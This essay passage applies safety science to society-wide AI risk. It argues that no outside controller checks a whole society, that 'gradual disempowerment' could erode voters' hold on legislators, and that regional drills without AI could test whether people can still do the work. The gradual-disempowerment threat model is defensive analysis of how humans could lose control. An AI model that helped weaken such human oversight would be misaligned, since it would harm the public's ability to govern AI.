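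Other parts of safety science depend on features that a society lacks. A hospital can list its AI tools and decide where its responsibility ends, but nobody could list every use of AI in a country. People would also disagree about which outcomes to prevent. Almost everyone regards a patient's death as a loss, but some voters might welcome a government that followed AI advice on most questions.

Investigators also learn by comparing cases, as they did after the crash of Alaska Airlines flight 261, when they compared the aircraft with others. There is only one global civilisation, and after a permanent collapse nobody would be able to apply the lessons. Researchers therefore have to learn from smaller failures, without knowing how closely these resemble a larger one.

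The most important difference is that a society has no controller outside itself. If a hospital's managers ignore a danger, a regulator can step in, and if the regulator fails, legislators can reform it. Legislators are at the top of Rasmussen's model, which does not explain what keeps them working in the public's interest. In a democracy, voters do much to keep them doing so, but companies and governments also influence what voters believe. Gradual disempowerment would weaken voters' influence over legislators, and no higher authority could restore it.

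Other countries can partly fill the gap by comparing results, refusing to copy a neighbour's mistakes and signing treaties, as they did to protect the ozone layer. A government can also use the hospital's withdrawal drill on a scale it can manage. It could not safely switch off AI across a whole country for a week, but it could have one region's grid operators work without it for a day, with the system ready to take over again, and count how many can still do the job.
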